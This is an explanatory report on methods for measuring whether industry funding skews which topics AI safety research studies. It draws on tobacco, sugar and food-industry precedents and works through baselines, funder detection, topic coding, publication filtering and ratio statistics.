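# Methods for Detecting Funding-Driven Topic Bias in AI Safety Research

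## What funding-driven topic bias is

Funding-driven topic bias, also called agenda bias, occurs when funders' interests change which questions researchers study. It concerns the spread of topics across many studies, each of which may be accurate. It is a concern in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, because the companies that build the largest systems also employ many of the field's researchers, fund others and control access to the systems. Such a company might publish a lot about some dangers of its products and nothing about others.

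The tobacco industry is a well-documented example. In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund research on indoor air, including second-hand smoke. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, reports that the Center awarded about $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993 to projects that a scientific advisory board had reviewed. Seventy per cent of its peer-reviewed projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Some examined whether carpets give off harmful fumes or whether an office plant improves the air, according to a talk in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). A study of carpet fumes could be accurate in every measurement and still be part of a programme that, in Bero's view, drew attention away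 from cigarettes.

The Center also received a smaller sum, about $4 million over the same years, which tobacco executives awarded directly. Almost two-thirds of those projects did concern second-hand smoke, but most of them measured people's exposure to smoke and not its effects on health. This suited the industry's argument that exposure was too low to matter. The gap is visible only when exposure and health effects are counted as separate topics. Under a broad heading such as "second-hand smoke", the executives' projects seem to give the danger plenty of attention.

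### Result bias and suppression

Barnes and Bero, in *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996), found that the projects the executives chose were also more likely than the peer-reviewed ones to support the industry's position. That points to a different problem, result bias, a tilt in the findings or conclusions of studies. Investigators can look for it by comparing different studies' answers to the same question. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, did this for drugs and medical devices. Akl and Khamis, in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (2019), report Cochrane's finding that studies with company sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

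That kind of check cannot detect topic bias, because the studies needed for comparison do not exist. Topic bias is a property of a research portfolio, not of a single paper. A portfolio is the division of an organisation's or a field's effort among topics, which researchers can measure in papers, staff, money or compute (the processing power that AI experiments use).

Suppressing finished findings is different from topic bias. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970, and its executives decided which of the laboratory's results to release. According to Bero, they withheld studies indicating that the smoke from a burning cigarette's tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The published work included a study linking lung cancer to green tea. The researchers had investigated and answered a question that was awkward for the company, so a list of the laboratory's projects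 would have shown no neglect of the subject.

Allegations against Meta involve both suppression and topic bias. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes documents that four Meta staff members gave to the US Congress. The four alleged that the company deleted and edited evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality products, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about such children. Meta says that any deletions protected the privacy of minors. Deleting evidence is suppression, while advising researchers not to collect it is closer to topic bias because the question never gets asked. An outsider who sees only the published papers cannot tell which occurred, because both result in missing papers.

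### The claim as a counterfactual

To allege topic bias is to say something about what would otherwise have happened. For any topic *t*:

topic bias in *t* = (share of research that *t* has) − (share that *t* would have had in the same field without the funder's interest)

The bias is positive if the funder's interest has increased a topic's share of papers and negative if it has reduced it. Since shares add up to 100%, the biases across all topics add up to zero, and a topic can lose share without losing any papers. Suppose 30 of a field's 100 papers deal with the harms of a product, and the manufacturer then pays for 100 more papers on other topics. The share of papers on those harms falls from 30% to 15%, a bias of minus 15 percentage points.

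"Without the funder's interest" can mean two things in this example. If the manufacturer's money disappears along with its interest, the field goes back to 100 papers, 30 of them on harm. If the money stays but the manufacturer no longer cares what the answers are, the field might have 200 papers, 60 of them on harm. The share is 30% in both cases, but the second has twice as many harm studies. Anyone who alleges a bias should say which case they mean, particularly in a field where companies pay for much of the work.

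Nobody can observe which topics a field would have studied without its funders, and funders do not award grants at random. Observing the field after a funder leaves does not reveal those topics either, because careers and methods outlast the grants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of heart research, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. That money often helped those scientists become prominent, and prominent scientists become the editors and reviewers who judge other people's work.

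Internal documents occasionally give some idea of what would have been studied without industry influence. In 1967 an advisory council of the US National Institute of Dental Research named three main areas for a programme to eradicate tooth decay, which were making mouth bacteria less destructive, delivering fluoride, and changing what people eat. In October 1969 the sugar industry's research foundation convened its own panel, which included eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee. The foundation sent the institute a report later that year. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, compared that report line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research proposals and found that 78% of the report had been incorporated into the call. Research that could have hurt the sugar industry was missing from the programme's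 priorities.

The 1967 list gives only a rough picture of the agenda before the industry influenced it. The institute's own scientists had already investigated enzymes against dental plaque and a vaccine against decay during the 1960s, and the industry later funded both, so some of the overlap would probably have existed anyway. Kearns and colleagues also relied on a single source of industry documents and could not interview the key actors.

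### Three possible baselines

Without such documents, an investigator has to replace the missing term with a baseline, which is the topic distribution used to judge a portfolio. There are three obvious candidates for the baseline, and each can mislead.

Independent research is the natural comparison to try. Here it means work with no detected employment, funding or collaboration tie to an AI developer. Company research means work by a developer's employees, and company-funded research means work by outside authors who receive money, compute or other support from a developer. Papers with undetected ties are counted as independent, which makes independent research look more like the other two kinds than it is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog to whom the company had given funding or fellowships, but a search of OpenAlex, a database of scholarly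 work, found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. The gap suggests that some ties go undetected but doesn't prove it, because the first figure counts people and the second counts publications.

A company can also shape research it has no ties to. Social media companies have given outsiders some data on what users post and share, but very little on how their recommendation systems work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that, as a result, independent researchers have also concentrated on user behaviour at the expense of platform design. Comparing a company's research portfolio with independent research of this kind understates the bias, because both lean the same way.

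Comparing a company's portfolio with independent research can also overstate the company's bias, because independent research is not necessarily neutral. Public money funded the tooth-decay programme, and ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* reviews the ways governments sway the academic research they take part in. Foundations choose topics too. If a foundation worries mainly about one class of AI risk and funds most of the independent work on it, a company's portfolio may look thin on that risk only by comparison with the foundation's.

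One could instead ask experts to rank topics by importance and compare the ranking with the research. But the experts work in the same field and are often paid by the same organizations. In the tooth-decay case, nearly the whole official committee had sat on the industry's panel. Researchers' views on industry's proper role in setting agendas also tend to correlate with whether they accept industry money, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). A ranking also doesn't show what share of papers each topic should get. The most important topic can deserve few papers because nobody yet has a good way to work on it or because a handful of studies would settle it.

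Records of actual harm, such as incident reports or hospital data, seem more solid because they do not rest on anyone's opinion of what matters, but they include only harms that have already happened and that somebody wrote down. This is a serious defect in a field where many researchers are trying to prevent events that have not happened yet. The company may also hold the records. Researchers who get social media data through official channels typically have to delete whatever the platform has removed, so their data understate the amount of harmful content, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out. The amount of harm is also an imperfect measure of the need for research, since a well-understood danger may cause a great deal of damage and call for enforcement more than for another study.

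### Evidence from other industries

Most of the systematic evidence on topic bias comes from health research. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed empirical work on the question from any field and included 36 articles. Nineteen compared research topics by type of sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour marketable products, processes or activities. Seven drew on internal industry documents, and ten asked researchers about their experiences. The University of Sydney gives the examples of medical companies, which tend to fund research on drugs and devices, and food companies, which tend to fund research on single nutrients that they can add to products and advertise.

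Each of the nineteen comparisons covers a single point in time, so they show that sponsors and topics are correlated but not that the sponsor's interest changed the topic. Fabbri and colleagues' conclusion that companies can pull research away from the questions most relevant to public health also depends on a baseline, which is their own judgement of which questions those are. Researchers also disagree about whether a skew exists. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies in which ties between companies and universities shifted academic agendas towards private needs and others in which they had no significant effect of this kind. The article criticises both groups of studies for relying on interviews, surveys and case studies, and adds that researchers may be unaware of what influences them.

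Even the first term of the subtraction can take a lot of work to measure. *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, published by Cambridge University Press, first compared topics across funders in 213 trials and 121 observational studies of nutrition and obesity. It found no statistically significant difference, but too few of the papers disclosed food-industry money for that result to mean much. The researchers then searched the websites of ten large food and drink companies for projects the companies said they had funded, and looked for the papers that came out of them. Only Coca-Cola and the Mars Center for Cocoa Health Science gave enough detail. Their 37 projects led to 204 publications, of which 40.7% dealt with physical activity, 22.1% with nutrients and 10.8% with highly processed foods.

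Later writers often repeat these numbers, sometimes incorrectly. Akl and Khamis present the 40% and the 10% as shares of projects, but they are shares of publications, and one publication could count under several topics. More importantly, the study had no comparison group of nutrition papers without industry funding, so the 40.7% share for exercise does not by itself measure bias.

Of the 24 Mars publications, 23 concerned nutrients and one concerned physical activity, while 82 of Coca-Cola's 180 (about 46%) concerned physical activity. The same people coded both sets with the same categories. Each portfolio suited its sponsor's products, since Mars uses cocoa, which contains compounds that might be good for the heart, and Coca-Cola sells a sugary drink and would rather discuss exercise. This is good evidence that the sponsor's identity predicts the topic, but it doesn't show why. A centre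 for cocoa research will naturally study cocoa, and Coca-Cola may simply have funded people who already worked on exercise.

### Other explanations, and four ways to look

The same uncertainty applies to any company's lopsided AI safety portfolio. The company may have steered its researchers, who would have studied something else with other funding. It may have selected people who already worked on topics it likes. Its staff may have expertise, for instance in training large models, that suits them better to some problems. They may have access to unreleased models and internal data, and so do research that outsiders can't. They may have joined the company because they sincerely believe its topics matter most. Or the company may study a wide range of questions but release only part of the work, which is known as the publication filter. A funder's interests can influence the choice of topics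 through steering and selection. Expertise and access can be confounders, meaning that they affect both who funds the work and which topics get studied, although a company also has some control over access when it decides who may examine its models.

Investigators can look for funding-driven topic bias in four ways. They can sort published papers by topic and compare those from companies with those from independent researchers. They can follow lines of research over time and look for ones that a company started and then dropped. They can ask researchers privately what they think most needs study and compare the answers with the work their employers assign them. They can also audit what companies disclose about their safety spending, which may reveal work that never leads to papers.

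## Linking papers to funders and sorting them by topic

To compare what companies study with what independent researchers study, an investigator needs a data set that lists each paper's funder and topic. Building one means collecting the papers, finding out who paid for them, sorting them by topic and estimating what is missing. A mistake at any step can look like topic bias or hide it.

### Finding the papers

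Investigators often start from a list of conferences or journals. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, picked two leading conferences in each of five fields of AI and looked up the papers in Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications. Scopus did not cover three of their first choices, including NeurIPS, a very large machine-learning conference, so they used others. Leaving out NeurIPS would remove many papers from a study of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, gathered 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences, and 1,038 of them (16%) came from NeurIPS.

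The choice of venues also affects how common each topic seems to be. Two of Roytburg and Miller's twelve conferences specialise in the ethics and fairness of AI, and they supplied 1,349 papers, or 21% of the total. The collection was almost evenly split, with 45.9% of papers on ethics and 44.6% on safety. Without those two conferences, safety papers would probably have outnumbered ethics papers by a wide margin, which matters to anyone using the collection as a baseline.

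Conference lists also leave out a lot of company research. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that OpenAI mostly publishes through its own channels and Meta released its report on the LLaMA language model only as a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they are not reviewed, many later appear as conference papers, and searching all of them was not feasible. Those reasons are sensible in a study of who collaborates with whom, but excluding preprints from a study of what companies choose to work on removes part of the evidence. The missing part may be unrepresentative, since a company may send one kind of work to conferences and put another kind on its website.

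Including web reports also requires deciding what counts as a paper. A developer may post dozens of short research notes on its site, while a university group publishes the same amount of work as two long papers. Counting every note would inflate the developer's paper count and skew its topic mix towards topics that suit short notes.

### Attaching funders

Gnewuch and Ruas relied mainly on acknowledgements, where papers thank their funders and from which Scopus extracts the funders' names. They started with the conference papers, followed citations two steps in both directions, and collected 78,333 funder names from the papers they reached. One person then looked up the roughly 4,200 names that occurred at least ten times and marked a funder as corporate if it was neither public nor non-profit. This produced 382 corporate names, which the researchers grouped into 216 companies by merging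 variants such as "Amazon" and "Amazon Research". Software then compared the remaining tens of thousands of names with the 216 and accepted any that were at least 90% similar. This added 2,754 corporate names, for a total of 3,136.

A person checked only 5% of the names on the list, but these accounted for 74% of all funder appearances, so the procedure probably covers large funders well. It is worse at finding small ones, because it misses any company that appears fewer than ten times and whose name does not resemble any of the 216. In AI safety, a young developer that has funded a handful of papers could easily be missed this way. The rule "neither public nor non-profit" is also awkward for AI, because Gnewuch and Ruas themselves describe OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation even though it sells access to its models. Because only one person checked the names, there is no way to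 know how often a second person would have disagreed.

With this list, Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding in 4,801 of 49,811 papers (9.6%). Another 25,190 papers had only public or non-profit funders, and 19,820 had no funders. They put the company-funded share at about 10% for 2018–2022, but their paper is inconsistent about whether the 49,811 papers cover those five years or the whole period since 1998. The yearly share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suspect it fell more because companies were moving away from conferences than because they were losing interest in AI research.

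Gnewuch and Ruas call the Scopus funding data a lower bound, since authors sometimes forget or omit a funder. The number is also low because people who work for a company seldom thank it for their salary, so a paper by Google's own staff may have no funding statement and be counted among the 19,820 papers without a funder. Treating that group as independent would mix company research into the comparison group. Checking authors' affiliations, the employers they list under their names, would catch most of these papers. Gnewuch and Ruas also collected affiliations but based their main analysis on acknowledgements.

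Another approach is to look into the recent history of each author. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, did this for 295 papers about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They counted a paper as tied to industry if any author had taken money from, worked for or collaborated with staff of Meta, Google, Microsoft or X in the three to five years before publication, depending on the journal's disclosure rules. How many ties they found depended heavily on where they looked:

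| Where they looked | Papers with a tie |
|---|---|
| Authors' affiliations | 8% |
| Statements of competing interests | 13% |
| Anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| Public data on the authors' past funding, jobs and collaborations | 49% |

Declarations of independence were also unreliable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a tie in 42% of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests.

The 49% here and the 10% from Gnewuch and Ruas cover different fields and measure different things. The 10% is the share of papers that a company helped to pay for, while the 49% is the share with at least one author who had a recent tie to a company. Collaboration was the most common tie, and a single joint paper with a Microsoft employee could be enough. The broader definition leaves fewer papers with company ties in the independent group, but it also moves papers into the company group that no company had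 any part in. Neither definition is clearly right, so it seems best to run the comparison with both and see whether the result changes.

### Support that leaves no trace

Besides awarding grants, companies give laboratories unconditional gifts, hand out API credits (free use of their models through a programming interface), donate computing power and hire academics as consultants. The usual sources of evidence differ in how much of this support they record.

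| Evidence of a tie | What it finds best | Gifts | API credits and compute | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliations | Company employees | Misses them | Misses them | Misses it |
| Acknowledgements and interest statements | Grants that authors declare | Only if authors mention them | Only if authors mention them | Only if authors mention it |
| Companies' lists of grants and fellowships | Awards that companies announce | Usually misses them | Only if the company names the recipients | Misses it |
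| CVs | Past jobs, grants and awards | Only if the researcher lists them | Rarely finds them | Only if the researcher lists it |

CVs can add a great deal of information about funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public data and found that the public data contained only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. But CVs take a long time to collect, many researchers don't post them, and each researcher decides what to include. CVs also don't link payments to particular papers.

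Authors' affiliations can miss ties to companies, as the interest statement in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' own paper shows. Two authors went to conferences where Google or Meta paid for the accommodation, and the same two gave a paid talk at Amazon. One was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received no money from it. Their research centre has had funding and cloud computing credits from Microsoft. None of this is visible from the authors' affiliations, which are all universities and research institutes. It is debatable whether these ties make the paper "company-funded", so a data set needs a written rule for such cases before anyone starts coding papers.

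Computing power and model access are probably the most important omissions from funding data for AI safety. Gnewuch and Ruas acknowledge that their funding data don't capture companies' contributions of models, data sets, computing power or expertise. A safety researcher may need early access to a developer's model more than the developer's money, and the developer can refuse access to people whose questions it dislikes. A data set based on funding would classify a researcher who relies on this access but takes no money from the developer as independent.

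### How missed ties shrink a gap

Company-funded papers that an investigator fails to recognise count as independent, and they can shrink the measured gap considerably.

Suppose companies funded 400 of a field's 1,000 papers. A topic takes up 10% of the company-funded papers (40) and 20% of the 600 independent ones (120), so the true gap is 10 percentage points. Now suppose the investigator recognises only 14% of the company-funded papers, or 56. If these are typical, 10% of them concern the topic. The investigator counts the other 344 as independent, which brings that group to 944 papers. About 154 of these are on the topic (the original 120 plus roughly 34 from the unrecognised papers), or 16.4%. The apparent gap is therefore about 6.4 points.

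In general, if companies funded a fraction *f* of the papers and the investigator recognises a fraction *d* of those:

apparent gap = true gap × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *f* × *d*)

Missed ties matter most in fields where company funding is common, because the "independent" group can then consist largely of company-funded work. If companies funded just 100 of the 1,000 papers, the same 14% detection rate would reduce the gap only slightly, from 10 points to 9.1.

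Calculating the true gap from the apparent one requires a good estimate of the detection rate. If 56 papers are recognised as company-funded and the detection rate is 14%, the true number is 400. If the rate were 5%, the true number would be 1,120, which is more than the data set contains.

The formula also assumes that the recognised papers are a random sample of the company-funded ones and that the investigator never labels an independent paper as company-funded. The first assumption could easily fail, perhaps because authors are less willing to name a company when they write about the harms of its products. If none of the 56 recognised papers were on that topic, its measured share would be zero in company-funded work and 16.9% in independent work, a larger gap than the true one. If authors on that topic were unusually careful to disclose, and 12 of the 56 recognised papers concerned it,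 the topic would seem more common in company-funded work (21%) than in independent work (16%). So missing data do not always make the measured gap too small. Investigators can test the first assumption by checking the CVs of a random sample of authors within each topic and seeing whether the detection rate differs between topics.

### Assigning topics

The easiest option is to use the subject labels a database already provides, but these are usually too broad. Gnewuch and Ruas used Scopus categories to see which fields papers cite. Industry-funded papers made 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funders and 72% for papers with none, which suggests a slightly narrower range of interests. However, eight of the ten fields were branches of computer science, and a category like "computer vision" includes both papers that make facial recognition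 more accurate and papers about its harms.

People can sort papers into much finer topics by reading them. The main danger is that knowing what the study is looking for will bias their choices. A coder who expects companies to avoid awkward subjects might file a borderline Google paper under "performance" and an identical university paper under "harms". To prevent this, someone should remove authors' names, affiliations and acknowledgements before two people code each paper independently. This blinding will often be incomplete in AI research, because coders can tell where a paper came from if it describes the training of a company's unreleased model.

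Two coders can agree often just by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between coders, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both coders accept half of all papers at random, they will agree 50% of the time. Observed agreement of 92.5% would then give a kappa of (0.925 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.85.

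Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers, too many to read quickly, so they began with a keyword search. They drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of each field and had two graduate researchers review them. They then tested the lists on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The lists caught 68 of the 75 safety papers and 60 of the 75 ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. Words like "robustness" and "transparency" also appear in papers on many other subjects. Keywords can also bias a study of funding, because companies and universities may use different words for the same thing. A list based on the vocabulary of company papers will find more company papers, so it is important to measure the error rates separately for each group of funders.

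To remove false positives, Roytburg and Miller gave the titles and abstracts of the papers that passed the keyword search to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's language model, and instructed it to judge each paper's main topic rather than just look for keywords. This cut the collection from 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but this seems to be the raw agreement mislabelled as kappa, because the two agreed on 111 of the 120 papers, which is exactly 92.5%. The real kappa was probably lower, though the agreement is still good.

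When a study of company influence uses a company's model to sort papers, the model could sort its developer's papers differently from others. There is no evidence that Gemini did this with Google's papers, and nothing in Roytburg and Miller's study depended on who funded the papers. Still, an investigator comparing funders could hide the authors' names from the model, repeat the sorting with models from other developers, and have people check a sample of each company's papers.

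Clustering avoids the need to define topics in advance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues linked papers that cite the same earlier works, a method called bibliographic coupling, and used software to find groups with many links among them. The software found five groups, each with 31 to 82 papers, and the researchers labelled them by subject. Clustering stops an investigator from defining categories to fit a theory, although someone still has to choose the settings and labels.

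Whom researchers cite depends partly on whom they know. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers gave other industry-funded papers a share of their citations about two percentage points higher than the average across types of funder. If company-funded authors tend to cite each other, a citation cluster might contain many company-funded papers because their authors know each other, even if people outside the group study the same subject. The resulting "topic" would partly reflect funding, so comparing funders across such topics would be somewhat circular. Also clustering the papers by the wording of their abstracts would help reveal this problem, as would asking blind coders to sort a sample by hand.

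### The border between safety and ethics

Even a perfectly reliable coder needs categories, and people in this field disagree about the most basic ones. Roytburg and Miller describe AI safety as a tradition concerned with technical control of AI systems, deceptive behaviour and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics as concerned with fairness, accountability and harms already happening. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to speculative disasters takes money and talent away from people whom AI is hurting now, while some engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. An investigator who wants to know whether companies neglect harms has to decide which category those harms belong in, without a neutral authority to consult.

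Roytburg and Miller used their keyword lists to separate safety papers from ethics papers. They divided the number of safety terms in each paper by the total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with only safety terms scored 1, a paper with only ethics terms scored 0, and anything in between was "mixed". The check of 120 decisions concerned whether papers belonged in the collection, so it provides little evidence about whether this scoring separates the two fields correctly. Some terms could have gone on the other list. "AI misuse" is a safety term, but "deepfakes" and "misinformation", which are typical misuses, are ethics terms.

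Placements like this can decide whether there is a gap. Suppose a company and a group of independent researchers have each published 100 papers:

| Topic | Company papers | Independent papers |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling AI systems | 50 | 50 |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 30 | 10 |
| Fairness | 20 | 40 |

If deepfakes and misinformation count as ethics, both portfolios are 50% safety and 50% ethics, and the company seems unbiased. If they count as safety, the same papers make the company's portfolio 80% safety and the independent one 60%, a 20-point gap. Counting them as ethics hides the fact that the company publishes half as much on fairness. Counting them as safety reveals a difference, but might lead people to think the company is unusually interested in controlling AI systems, when it publishes as much on that as everyone else.

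The share of work counted as mixed also depends on whether a study classifies papers or people. In Roytburg and Miller's data, only 9.5% of papers were mixed, but 51% of authors with at least two papers were. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, which they interpret as a schism between the two fields. Both findings depend on the keywords used to separate the fields, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that a different taxonomy could give different numbers.

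The best protection against a result that depends on how topics are grouped is to code narrow topics first and combine them later. If the data set records "deepfakes", "hiring discrimination" and "deceptive models" separately, readers who disagree with the investigator's grouping can change it and recalculate. The investigator should also choose the main grouping before looking at who funded the papers, then report the result under that grouping and at least one alternative. A gap between funders that appears under only one grouping is weak evidence of topic bias.

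### The publication filter

A data set with perfect funders and perfect topics would still contain only what organisations decided to release. If a company releases some topics more readily than others, its published portfolio will differ from its real one. For any topic *t*:

published share of *t* = (true share of *t* × release rate of *t*) / (sum of true share × release rate over all topics)

The denominator just makes the published shares add up to 100%, so a topic's published share is proportional to its true share times its release rate.

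Suppose a company spends 20% of its research effort on the harms of its products, and publishes 30% of that work and 60% of its other research. The published work on harms is then 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 of the company's total research, and the other published work is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Harms therefore make up 0.06 / 0.54, or about 11%, of what the company publishes. An outsider would conclude that the company puts about half as much effort into the subject as it does.

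The two release rates affect the published share only through their ratio. If the company released 5% of its work on harms and 10% of the rest, the published share would again be 11%. Outsiders could not distinguish this company from one that spent 11% of its effort on harms and released everything.

Release rates at technology companies may vary by topic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note in a 2025 essay that company scientists generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. They discuss a study in which Facebook employees reported that banning several key accounts reduced hate speech. Facebook has had trouble with hate speech since it began and has presumably tried many remedies, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper from the company about one that failed. This is suggestive, but it is an argument from absence, and academics also tend not to publish failures.

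The evidence about Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is more direct. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the reported changes as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The new rules particularly affected work that might reveal product weaknesses or commercially valuable techniques.

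Two of the reported cases involve research that a safety data set might well include. According to ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?*, DeepMind held back a paper that found its Gemini model to be worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another that analysed security flaws in OpenAI's technology. It held back the second because people inside worried that it would look like retaliation. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also describes the newspaper's report as covering research on the weaknesses of both companies' models. DeepMind responded, according to ZDNet Korea, that it still publishes hundreds of papers and that it releases security research after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem. Nolan adds that DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

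These articles all repeat one *Financial Times* report based on anonymous insiders, so they count as a single piece of evidence. The report makes it plausible that DeepMind filters its publications, but it doesn't establish how the filter changes the mix of topics in its published work. Blocking papers about weaknesses would make safety topics look rarer than they are, while blocking papers about valuable techniques would make them look more common, since most of those papers presumably concern how to build better models. None of the articles gives the numbers needed to work out the net effect, which are how many papers researchers submitted for internal approval on each topic and how many DeepMind approved.

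Even a temporary embargo can distort a comparison. Suppose a company starts delaying papers on one topic by six months on 1 January but releases everything else immediately. By the end of December, outsiders have seen a full year of other papers but only half a year of papers on the delayed topic. In that year's data, the embargo looks the same as a release rate of 50%. The effect fades over time if the company's output is steady, so investigators should leave a gap between the last papers they count and the date they collect the data.

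Later reporting is consistent with a more secretive industry but does not measure the filter. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, describes companies keeping research private that they might once have shared. Nolan reports that, according to Zeki Data, a firm that tracks the movement of AI staff, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. However, the current and former staff Nolan interviewed mainly mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

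Outsiders know about the DeepMind rules only because insiders talked, and talking may be getting riskier. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a dispute in autumn 2026 over a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that bars staff from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. Google has dropped the lifetime part for new employees, and an executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave, but existing contracts have not changed. Former employees are among the few people who could tell an investigator what a company studied and never released, and the clause may make some of them less willing to do so, even though it does not directly concern the approval of papers.

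## Comparing the topics of company and independent research

After identifying each paper's funder and topic, an investigator calculates what share of each group's papers deal with each topic, divides one group's share by the other's, and checks whether chance could explain the differences. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) is an early example covering AI as a whole. It compares articles with a company author to those without one, and reports that academics specialised more in health, including MRI scans and pandemics, and in the ethical and legal implications of AI.

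*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for AI safety, though it compares companies with universities rather than company-funded papers with independent ones.

### How Strauss and colleagues counted papers

The study covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that these institutions published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers are mostly about systems that produce text. Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", and took others from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

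To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which roughly halved the collection. They then used an OpenAI language model to remove papers that were not about safety or reliability, leaving 383 from companies and 795 from universities (1,178 in total). The model also sorted these papers into eight categories, such as alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues report no human check of these decisions, and they name three different OpenAI models in different parts of the paper, so the sorting would be hard to repeat exactly.

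They usually counted fractions of papers, a method called fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper. An author with several employers counts for only one of them. Fractional authorship stops an institution from getting full credit for a paper when it contributed only one of fifty authors.

Companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Companies still devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety or reliability overall, about 16% compared with 12% for universities.

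The study's best-known numbers come from a separate count. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers, not only the safety papers, for keywords on eight high-risk subjects that matter once people are using a system, such as medical uses, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive behaviour. After the adjustment for authorship, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) and 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%) dealt with at least one of these subjects. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" such risks. But universities also published little about them, and their share was less than two percentage points higher.

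### Ratios of shares

Adding the eight subjects together hides large differences between them. To see these, an investigator can calculate a ratio for each topic. If companies published *a* papers on a topic out of *A* in total, and universities published *b* out of *B*:

ratio = (*a* / *A*) / (*b* / *B*)

A ratio of 1 means that both groups gave the topic the same share of their papers, and a ratio of 0.5 means that companies gave it half the share that universities did. Ratios from small counts are unreliable, so each one needs an interval. A common approximation for a 95% interval is:

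lower end = ratio / e^(1.96 × *s*), upper end = ratio × e^(1.96 × *s*)

where *s* = √(1/*a* − 1/*A* + 1/*b* − 1/*B*)

For misinformation, companies had 8 papers out of 1,527 (0.52%) and universities had 53 out of 3,578 (1.48%). The ratio is about 0.35. The value of *s* is 0.38, so the interval runs from 0.35 divided by 2.1 to 0.35 multiplied by 2.1, or from about 0.17 to 0.74. Applying the same formula to the other counts that Strauss and colleagues published gives these results:

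| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Ratio | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.35 | 0.17–0.74 |
| Medical uses | 9 | 53 | 0.40 | 0.20–0.80 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 0.59 | 0.28–1.21 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.27–2.00 |
| Behavioural risks | 6 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.34–2.24 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 1.09 | 0.45–2.68 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.56 | 0.26–9.34 |
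| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 2.01 | 1.17–3.45 |

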